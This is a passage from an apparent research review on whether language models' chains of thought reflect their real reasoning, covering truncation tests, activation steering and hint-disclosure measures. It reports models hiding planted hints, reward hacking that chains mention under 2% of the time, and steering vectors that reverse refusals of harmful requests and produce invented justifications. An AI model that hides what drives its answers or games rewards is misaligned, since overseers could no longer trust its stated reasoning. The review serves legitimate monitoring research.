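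GPT-3.5 relied on its chain of thought for some tasks but not others. On GSM8K, a correct chain raised its accuracy from 74% to 100% and a corrupted one lowered it to 2%. On addition of large numbers, its accuracy stayed near 78% with either chain, but fell to 23% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, even though the chain stayed the same. Across four models and six tasks, the answer depended on the chain alone in 4 of the 24 combinations, on both chain and prompt in 10, on the prompt alone in 5, and on neither in 5.

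Worked examples in the prompt slightly strengthened the chain's influence. The average effect of changing the chain was 0.208 with no examples, 0.251 with two and 0.229 with eight, while the effect of changing the prompt fell by about half. This is the only evidence here comparing ways of prompting, and it suggests that "prompted" isn't a uniform category either.

Training seemed to weaken the chain's influence. Bao and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, each with the same four examples in its prompt:

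| Version | Effect of the chain | Effect of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.204 | 0.111 | 31.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.179 | 0.156 | 30.0% |
| After preference training as well | 0.138 | 0.066 | 27.5% |

The preference training, which used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reduced the chain's effect but reduced the prompt's effect more, so the chain mattered slightly more relative to the prompt than in the base model. Part of the decline in the chain's effect may come from falling accuracy, because corrupting the chain can't lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong. The results for instruction tuning are clearer, since the chain's effect fell while the prompt's rose. None of this training rewarded correct answers, so these results are weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

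### What rewarding correct answers does

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked how much models relied on their chain of thought during RL. They trained small instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, separately on 40 tasks such as rotating a matrix or solving a geometry problem. The reward depended on the final answer, not on the content of the chain.

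Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a form of early answering. They cut the chain after each token k, record the probability p_k of the model's final answer, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the gap between them widens. With base-2 logarithms, if the full chain gives the answer a probability of 1, a cut that lowers that probability to 0.9 contributes 0.05 and a cut that lowers it to 0.2 contributes 0.61.

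The second measure is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, is given the chain with its stated answer removed and works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of chains for which the two answers match. Despite its name, SR is closest to what Jia and colleagues call completeness, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the chain.

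CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the answer was largely determined before the chain began. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks that started with low values rarely improved, which suggests that RL mostly preserves the model's existing use of the chain.

To check whether those chains really contributed nothing, the researchers trained new models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the models with chains. On the other tasks, the models with chains scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that CIR measures something real, because the comparison doesn't involve cutting a chain.

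*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a similar truncation check. In nearly all of its RL-trained models, the final answer became more probable as the model was given more of the chain. This is compatible with the findings of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who also found many tasks on which the chain mattered.

A chain may be idle because the task doesn't need one or because the model never learned to write a useful one. The researchers tested the second possibility on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. Before RL, they trained the model to imitate a few chains written by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model:

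| Imitated chains | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without imitated chains to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of them. So a useful chain existed for these tasks, but RL alone hadn't produced it. Imitation may also have made the model worse at answering early, as it seems to have done in the distilled models, but that wouldn't explain the higher accuracy.

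### Rewarding reliance itself

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward. Either addition raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. This seems to be an easy way to make models use their chains, although a model can score well on a truncation test without reasoning any better.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a puzzle game. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's reasoning chains averaged 1,890 tokens. Adding CIR to the reward shortened them to 316 tokens, and adding an early-answering reward shortened them to 350. Only about 30% of these shorter chains explicitly derived the final answer. The researchers suspect that the model learned to leave out useful information. If its answer is close to a guess, almost any cut to the chain will change it, which raises the reward.

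Accuracy held up on the kinds of task the model had trained on, as in the earlier result. On five unfamiliar tasks, it fell to 34.2% with either truncation reward, compared with 41.8% when only correct answers were rewarded. A reward based on inserted mistakes reduced the share of chains containing self-correction from 18% to 12%, presumably because a model that catches errors looks as if it isn't relying on its chain.

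Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the steps and leaves their content alone. If s is the original chain, s̃ a shuffled one and ℓ the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the score is

F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(s̃)

A correct response gets a higher reward if shuffling its steps makes its answer less likely. Chains stayed long, at 1,762 tokens, and accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks rose to 46.8%. But the researchers calculate ℓ with a frozen copy of the model from before RL, so the score shows that the order of the steps affects the answer's probability under the original model. It doesn't directly show that the trained model relies on the steps.

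The CRoS model was also more sycophantic and refused unanswerable questions less often. Its sycophancy score across four kinds of planted hint was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after ordinary RL and 0.106 before any RL. CIR training raised the score to 0.191, while SR training left it at 0.106. The researchers' explanation is that a model that relies more on its chain is more exposed to whatever gets into that chain. The CIR and SR results fit this explanation, because SR rewards a chain that another model can follow and doesn't measure how much the trained model itself relies on it.

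Basu and Chakraborty found a similar link across 11 models, with a correlation of 0.53 between sycophancy and their combined score for reliance. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the problem with unusable answers also affects the score.

When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time with CRoS, compared with 18.8% after ordinary RL. But if the sycophancy score is the share of answers that switch to the hint, the model also switched more often with CRoS, and the share of answers that switched without acknowledgment rose from roughly 11% to 14%.

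### Harder questions make the chain matter more

How hard a question is for a model can affect reliance more than the model's training does. Jia and Mu ran their test, in which a model continues its chain after an altered step, on GSM8K, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the rate of wrong answers, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
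|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For the two instruction-tuned models, the errors had a larger effect where accuracy was lower. Differences between the edits used on GSM8K and those used on the other two sets don't explain this pattern. When Jia and Mu used similar text edits on GSM8K, Gemma's rate was only 6.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same throughout, its rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

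The paper attributes 98.8% of the explained variation in Gemma's results to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. These percentages cover only the variation that the two factors and their interaction explain. The paper also defines difficulty by the group of tasks a question came from, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty. The differences within MMLU are more convincing.

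The same questions can be much harder for one model than for another, even when the models are closely related. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% on MATH500 and the model trained from it by RL scored 96%. One remedy is to sample several answers per question from each model, then choose a set of questions for each that it gets right at the same rate, perhaps seven times in ten, even if the two sets differ.

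The distilled model doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the lowest accuracy on two of the three sets but was the least affected by errors overall. This seems to contradict Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that distilled models rely on their chains the most. But a model can need a chain and still reject a bad step in it, especially if it has learned to check its work. Jia and Mu altered the explanation this model writes after its reasoning ends. If the model could still see the original reasoning, it could have recovered the right answer from it, and the low rates would be weak evidence about whether it relies on that reasoning.

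### Is "trained" one category?

The best way to isolate the effect of one kind of training is to compare the same model before and after it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) does this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which was trained on supervised examples, then on preferences, then by RL on correct answers. Dalton had the model add long numbers and gave the reasoning chains from each stage to the model at the other stages. Chains from after RL led to the highest accuracy whichever stage received them. After RL, statements about carried digits influenced the answer more than randomly chosen controls did. They had similar influence after preference training, but without a comparable gain in accuracy. So in this model, preference training made the answer sensitive to the right parts of the chain, and RL made the chains better at producing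 correct answers.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about RL. They inserted a flawed argument at the start of a reasoning model's chain. A model passed if the argument affected its reasoning or answer and it explained any change of position. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. In comparisons within model families, supervised training tended to preserve the pass rate, while adding RL could lower it, by 10 to 14 points according to Basu and Chakraborty. Most failures were unexplained changes of position. A model that drops a bad argument without saying so and then solves the problem properly would fail this test, though it may well use its own reasoning.

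In a case study in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a model concealed planted cues more often after preference training than before, and RL did not significantly change how often it did so.

Dividing trained models into RL-trained and distilled isn't enough. With Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' method, two models that both finished with the same RL had a CIR of 0.05 or 0.4, depending on whether they had first imitated 64 chains, though both would carry the same label. Meanwhile, the RL-trained QwQ-32B and the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained almost the same amount from their chains on GPQA.

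The trained models most relevant to a comparison with steering are those that went straight from a base model to RL, because steering reproduced their gains best. They may also be the models whose chains are least certain to affect their answers, since they never had worked examples to imitate. None of these studies tested the Open-Reasoner-Zero models that Venhoff and colleagues used, so it is still unmeasured how much the trained models that steering imitates most closely rely on their chains.

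## What happens to the written reasoning when activations are steered

No published study appears to have truncated or corrupted chains of thought induced by a steering vector. The closest experiments steer models toward a particular answer, toward a decision such as whether to refuse a request, or toward using a reasoning step they have already written. In each case, researchers could examine the written reasoning while the model was being steered.

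Most of these vectors push toward a particular outcome, while the feature that He and colleagues raised only triggers an explanation. This difference largely determines how much we can learn about steered chains of thought from the experiments.

### Answers that are readable before the chain begins

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four yes-or-no tasks: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a described order of three things, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples with chains of thought.

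To test whether the answers depended on the written reasoning, the researchers took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with "...", and asked for the answer. In a separate test, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

They also checked whether the answer was readable from the activations just before the chain. For this they used the vector described earlier, the difference between the average activations that precede "yes" and "no" answers. If a new question's activations point along this vector, the model will probably answer "yes". The AUC measures how well such a probe works. It is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the five models:

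| Task | Accuracy gained from a chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 7% | 68% | 1.00 |
| Logic | 10 points | 6% | 32% | 0.75 |
| Social acceptability | 0 points | 1% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Sports | 9 points | 24% | 36% | 0.91 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before they write anything. The probe results fit this, since they are almost perfect on the two tasks where chains of thought don't help and worst on logic, where they help most.

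But an accurate probe doesn't show that the model has already chosen an answer. One question describes a man who speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If the activations represent that something is out of place, a probe can predict the answer, even if the model would reach that answer only by writing about the iPhone. Cox and colleagues found that their vectors point more toward general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, than toward the answer labels.

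The removal test has problems too. On the logic task, Qwen2.5-3B was 11 points more accurate with a chain than without one, yet removing the chain changed none of its 50 answers. On sports, removing the chain changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers. The model ordinarily got 89% right with a chain and 78% right without one, so at most a quarter of its correct answers should have changed. Unlike the ordinary prompt without a chain, the removal test kept the chains in the worked examples, and a row of dots after four full chains may have confused the model.

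The anachronism results show why one test isn't enough. The models could nearly always answer without the chain, but they followed a misleading chain 68% of the time. Cox and colleagues suggest that the model forms an answer early but readily changes it. Alternatively, the model might have no settled answer and work one out from the text it is given, which would be the question in one test and the edited chain in the other.

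### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues then added the vector at every token after the prompt, pushing the model toward the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. For comparison, they added random directions of the same size, at right angles to the vector. For every model and task, the vector changed more answers than the random directions. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because random directions changed fewer answers in these larger models. In many of the other cases, strong random steering changed close to half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

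In one example, a model judged whether a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and answered correctly. With steering toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the chain of thought contains a false premise and the answer follows from it.

In the other kind of failure, non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. In one question about a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest, Gemma 2 2B had to judge whether it was plausible that limes are the cheapest. When steered toward "no", the model wrote that limes are the cheapest and then answered that the statement was implausible.

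Many of the chains had both false premises and an answer that didn't follow. In one set of 200, the language model that classified the chains labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Cox and colleagues checked the classifier by having it label the same 200 again, and it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. One chain with both faults, about whether it is appropriate to wish you were disabled, includes the nonsense word "choyevness". Chains with both faults became more common with stronger steering, so part of the effect is probably general damage, although the comparison with random directions shows that damage can't explain all of it.

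According to those labels, the new answer didn't follow from the chain in 148 of the 200 cases. Cox and colleagues argue that this non-entailment counts against the idea that the vector works by changing the chain, because the chain stays mostly correct while the answer changes. Their argument is convincing for those cases, but the direct push on the answer, described earlier, could produce them without changing any decision the model had already made.

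Confabulation is harder to interpret. Once the chain states that Messi plays basketball, "yes" is the reasonable answer, and an unsteered model might give it too. On sports questions, the misleading chains changed 36% of the unsteered model's answers. So in some confabulated cases, the model may well have relied on a chain that the vector had made wrong.

### Can vectors also change a reasoning model's answer?

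Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, and the vector changed its answers hardly more often than random directions did. The probe was also less accurate than in the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9 but steering still didn't work. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out the answer mostly within the chain of thought, perhaps because reinforcement learning puts pressure on the chain to be useful.

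The result could also come from the design of this one model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left the model out of their steering experiments because they thought a mixture of experts needs a different steering technique.

They did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and found large effects. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or to reply without one. A probe could predict this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The researchers built a vector from the same activations and added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. At the highest strengths, these are the shares of decisions that changed, out of 100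 cases in each direction:

| Model and benchmark | From no tool to a tool call | From a tool call to no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions. So trained reasoning doesn't in general protect a model from this kind of steering.

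In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusts volume but that the user might want to play the song with it, and then set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the responses that steering changed. On When2Call, they agreed on a label for 58 responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the reasoning included invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call. When steering pushed away from a tool call, the changed reasoning mostly hedged and reconsidered, probably because a model needs no invented facts to decline to act.

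Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalization of a decision made in advance, but one of their results allows another reading. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning switched on than with it off (62% against 29% for adding tool calls on When2Call, and 49% against 18% for removing them). If the chain only rationalized a decision that the vector had already fixed, switching it off should make little difference. The vector may instead have shaped the chain, which may then have led the model to the new decision. A longer response may also just give the vector more tokens to act on.

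Steering can also transfer badly to distilled models. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, looked for a direction that controls how often a model gives the biased answer to questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength moved the rate smoothly between 31% and 69% on three kinds of bias. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture, the rate varied by only about five points and showed no steady trend, although a probe could still read the distinction from the activations.

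Liu and Sreedhar conclude from this only that one fixed method, at strengths that work in the ordinary model, can fail in the distilled one. They don't rule out that a better-calibrated vector would work. Strength matters: Esakkiraja and colleagues had to use larger multiples for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL because its activations there were much larger. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also isn't generally hard to steer. Ward, Lin and colleagues made it backtrack more often, He and colleagues steered it into reasoning, and a vector can also change whether it refuses a request.

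### How much the text carries and how much the vector does

That last result comes from Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, and it is the nearest thing to the chain swaps suggested earlier. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused and counted how often steering reversed the refusal. They varied which chain the model had in front of it and whether the vector was on when it answered:

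| Chain | Vector during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | On | 39% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | 48% |

The vector reversed 39% of refusals even though the original chain of thought that led to them was kept. This is its direct effect, since it can't have worked by changing the text. A second vector reversed 43% under the same conditions.

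Removing the chain raised the figure to 70%. Yang and colleagues infer that the original chain kept the model refusing, which would be a clear case of causal reliance. This inference is reasonable, but two problems from the earlier tests also apply. The model could have copied a decision stated at the end of the original chain, and a distilled model without its usual chain may be easier to steer in any direction.

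The 48% is the clearest evidence that steered text can affect an outcome by itself. The vector was off when the model answered, yet the text it had written under steering reversed about half the refusals. When the vector stayed on, 94% were reversed. For at least 46 of the 100 requests, then, a rewritten chain led to a reversal only with the vector on. Those chains left out something that helped decide the outcome, so they weren't complete in Jia and colleagues' sense.

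These results support the idea that both paths operate, and they roughly indicate how large the effects are for one decision in one model. They don't show that the reasons in the chain caused the decision. Yang and colleagues noticed that unsteered chains stressed ethical reasons and steered ones left them out, but they didn't check this across all the samples or remove those reasons to see whether the decision changed. The classifier that counted reversals agreed with human labels only 86% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

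*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes the kind of comparison that Cox and colleagues suggested, in which steering stops before the answer. Qwen3-4B made choices that reveal attitudes to risk and loss, with steering applied either to all generated tokens or only to the reasoning. Steering only the reasoning didn't reliably reduce the overall shift in choices, and on several tasks the two conditions gave similar patterns. This suggests that much of the effect went through the reasoning. However, the comparison used only one, fairly large, steering strength. The model could also still attend to the steered activations stored for each reasoning token, which may have carried some of the effect independently of the words.

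Steering can also change the written reasoning while leaving the answers mostly unchanged. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering made Gemma-3 12B mention planted cues more often, but the model followed the cues about as often as before.

### A direction that makes a model use a step

In the experiments so far, the vector changes what the model writes or decides. Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction that changes how much the model uses a step it has already written. They averaged the activations at the end of steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9, did the same for steps with a score of zero, and subtracted one average from the other to get what they call the TrueThinking direction.

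They tested it in both directions, on problems that the model could answer correctly before it reached the step in question:

- In the engagement test, the model stays correct even after the researchers corrupt the step, so it seems to be ignoring it. They add the direction to the step's tokens and count how often the answer becomes wrong.
- In the disengagement test, the corrupted step leads the model to a wrong answer. They subtract the direction and count how often the correct answer comes back.

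The direction came from AMC problems, which are from American high-school mathematics competitions, and the researchers also tried it on the MATH dataset and on AIME. These are the shares of answers that changed, with the figure for a random vector of the same size in brackets:

| Model | Test | AMC | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Engagement | 55.0% (4.0%) | 49.8% (2.0%) | 55.5% (1.5%) |
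| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Disengagement | 55.7% (26.9%) | 69.2% (30.2%) | 53.6% (21.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Engagement | 17.6% (3.5%) | 14.0% (5.0%) | 38.0% (2.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Disengagement | 35.3% (20.6%) | 54.2% (47.9%) | 47.1% (29.4%) |

The Qwen results are strong, and they hold on problems that weren't used to derive the direction. The Llama results are weaker. On MATH, a random vector restored the correct answer almost as often as the real vector did, so much of that effect may come from disturbing the corrupted step enough to make it unusable. All the figures are for whichever layer worked best, which inflates the results for both kinds of vector.

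Adding the direction increased the model's attention to the step by an average of 193%, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. Attention doesn't seem to be the whole mechanism, though. In the engagement test with the Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues changed far fewer answers by scaling up the attention directly than by using the direction. In the Llama model, however, scaling up the attention did better than the direction on AMC problems.

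The engagement test counts any wrong answer as evidence that the model followed the error. Suppose the basketball chain contains 10 where it should have 12. A steered model that uses this step should answer 40. If it answers 37, the vector has probably just disrupted its computation. Reporting how often wrong answers match the one the error implies would distinguish these cases.

Another experiment in the same paper is less open to this objection because success means a correct answer. It used cases where the model had written a correct self-check but still gave a wrong answer because earlier steps had been corrupted. Adding the vector over the self-check recovered the correct answer in about 51% of cases at the best layer. The written reasoning was the same with and without the vector, so the vector must have changed how the model processed that reasoning, most likely how much it used the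 self-check.

### Whether steering restores the model's normal computation

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a steering vector works by restoring the state a model is normally in when it performs a task. They began with a case where an edited activation clearly becomes part of the model's computation.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a position through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of each state depends on the order of the moves, and the rest depends only on which moves have occurred. At the token where the model had written this bit, they changed the activations to represent the opposite value but left the token itself unchanged. The model then computed its next state from the altered value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle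 and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind produced that result about 2% of the time.

With the same edit in place, changing the next move changed the model's next state accordingly. So the model used the edited state in its computation, and the edit didn't just push it toward a particular output. The equivalent in the basketball problem would be a chain that shows 12 while the activations over that token represent 10, so the model goes on to write 40. The written steps matter here because the model stores the state at the token, but the visible word doesn't determine what the model reads from it.

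Next, they tested ordinary steering on tasks that need only a one-word answer. The tasks were changing a verb to the past tense with a Qwen model and translating from English to Spanish with a Llama model. The prompt contained mismatched examples, so the model didn't know what the task was, and the vector had to make up for this. As a reference, they replaced the activations at the last prompt token, from the chosen layer upward, with those from a prompt whose examples were correct. They measured how far each intervention raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative, as a share of the reference effect:

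| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the strength that works | 54% | 82% |
| Same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| The natural activation itself | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Steering therefore produced the right answer without recreating the model's normal activation at that layer. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same size worked at least as well as the intended one, which makes it doubtful that the vector represented the task. In Llama, only the intended vector had much effect.

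Adding the vector and then subtracting it a few layers later removed the task-specific effect. Shih and colleagues found no sign that the model quickly turned the added vector into a lasting internal state. They chose one task and one layer in each model because steering worked well there. They also intervened only at the last prompt token, so the natural state may be spread over places they didn't test.

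He and colleagues' steering also uses a large push at one layer. Their formula raises a feature's value a by a multiple of its average size:

a′ = a + α × (average of |a|)

At the strength of 15 mentioned earlier, the push is therefore 15 times the feature's average activity. This 15 isn't directly comparable with the 26 or 77, which describe the whole activation vector.

An unnatural push may matter less if it happens only once, because the model then writes the rest of the chain without further interference.

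The model may also counteract the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models steered off topic sometimes corrected themselves partway through an answer while the steering was still on. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary correct answers, and still 2.1 times as active after the model returned to the topic. The correction reduced the vector's effect without removing it. If something similar happens in continuously steered reasoning, a "wait" in the chain could be a reaction to the vector rather than to a mathematical mistake.

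### From pushed answers to induced reasoning

The invented premises are the finding least likely to carry over to steering that induces reasoning. The model called Messi a basketball player because the vector pushed it toward "yes" and it wrote a premise to fit. A vector that triggers reasoning doesn't favor any answer, so it gives the model no particular answer to justify. The features copied in the experiment by Chen and colleagues came from a run on the same question, so they could have carried information about its answer, unlike a vector that is the same for every question.

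A steered model could still have an answer before it starts reasoning, and its chain could justify that answer. How often this happens must depend on the task. Raising He and colleagues' feature increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, so at least 48.8% of its answers changed from wrong to right. The chains for those answers can't have been written to support the answers the model gave under the direct prompt. On tasks like judging whether an action is socially acceptable, where the models were about as accurate without a chain, steered chains are probably as post-hoc as prompted ones.

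That argument doesn't show that the text produced the new answers, because the text and the vector could each contribute, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The vector probably contributes a smaller share here, since theirs pushed toward one of two decisions, and a vector that only encourages explanation has much less to add when the model answers.

Changes in the length and wording of steered chains are weaker evidence. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA in a direction meant to improve logical reasoning. Chains that were correct without steering became about 2 steps longer, and those that were incorrect became about 10 steps shorter. The steered chains used "so" 18.3% more often and had 16.7% fewer words like "think" and "assume". The paper interprets the shorter chains as a sign that steering prunes unproductive loops. But almost any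 change to the run would probably cause some of the shortening, because chains that went wrong by looping are unusually long. The word counts show a more deductive style, which a model could adopt without relying on its steps any more than before.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a vector that sets off reasoning also points partly along the TrueThinking direction, which makes a model use its steps. If it does, steered chains could be more faithful than prompted chains with the same words, and if it points partly the opposite way, they could be less faithful. Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues both worked with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the two directions already exist for the same model. A first check could measure the angle between them at a shared layer, which would take little compute.

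## Whether the reasoning admits what influenced the answer

Most researchers measure disclosure with the hint test, which comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is (A). Models like GPT-3.5 often followed these features and wrote reasoning that justified the resulting answers without mentioning the features.

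### From a planted hint to a percentage

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, usually one that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Have another model judge whether each of those chains admits the hint's influence.

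In one example, the question is which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly answers Mississippian. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. The hint's influence is explicit in one reasoning chain, where the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but the professor chose Hohokam. In another, the model writes that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor.

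Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions this way. The model keeps its answer on 70, switches to the hinted answer on 24 and switches to some other answer on 6. If the chain admits the hint's influence in 6 of the 24 cases, then

disclosure rate = 6 / 24 = 25%

The other 76 questions don't count, even if their chains often mention the professor.

Some of the 24 may not belong in the calculation either. Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason, while most of their hints changed 10% to 30%. If the hint was weak, it may not have influenced some of the answers whose reasoning didn't mention it.

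### Prompted and trained models

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones. All the prompts ended with "Let's think step by step", so the ordinary models wrote prompted chains. These are the disclosure rates for four kinds of hint:

| Hint | Best ordinary model | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
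| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A long argument for one option | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 disclosed the professor's influence 59% of the time, while V3 did so 7% of the time. When the hint was only a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's disclosure rate was close to zero.

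Reasoning models often write chains two to five times as long as ordinary models do, so they might mention the hint just because they mention more things. To guard against this, Chua and Evans told the judge to count a chain only if it described the hint as changing the answer. They also checked how often chains described an influence that hadn't occurred, and the reasoning models still did much better. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning didn't help much.

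Distillation seems to pass on some of this tendency to disclose influences. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the ordinary version almost never did. The distilled model admitted the black square's influence only 9% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results, described earlier, also varied a lot with the hint.

Chua and Evans suspect that preference training discourages ordinary models from admitting influence. A reward model that scores the whole response may give a lower score to a chain of thought that defers to a professor. They couldn't test developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses with the same answer. Excluding ties, it preferred the response that didn't admit influence in 63% to 71% of pairs. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with the earlier case study, in which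 preference training, unlike RL, made a model conceal cues more often. R1 may therefore admit influence more often because it had less preference training, rather than because of RL.

Models trained with RL can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found disclosure rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Further RL on correct answers raised disclosure modestly before the gains leveled off. Chen, Benton and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. As RL made models use the hints more, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

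These results can fit with Chua and Evans's. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that statements in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may bring no benefit. A model that is unsure whether to trust a professor's opinion may do better by weighing it in writing, but it has nothing to weigh if following the hint always earns the reward.

Young's study covers 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure of the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Young thinks training method explains more, but the models also differ in their data and architecture. The study also has no prompted model for comparison.

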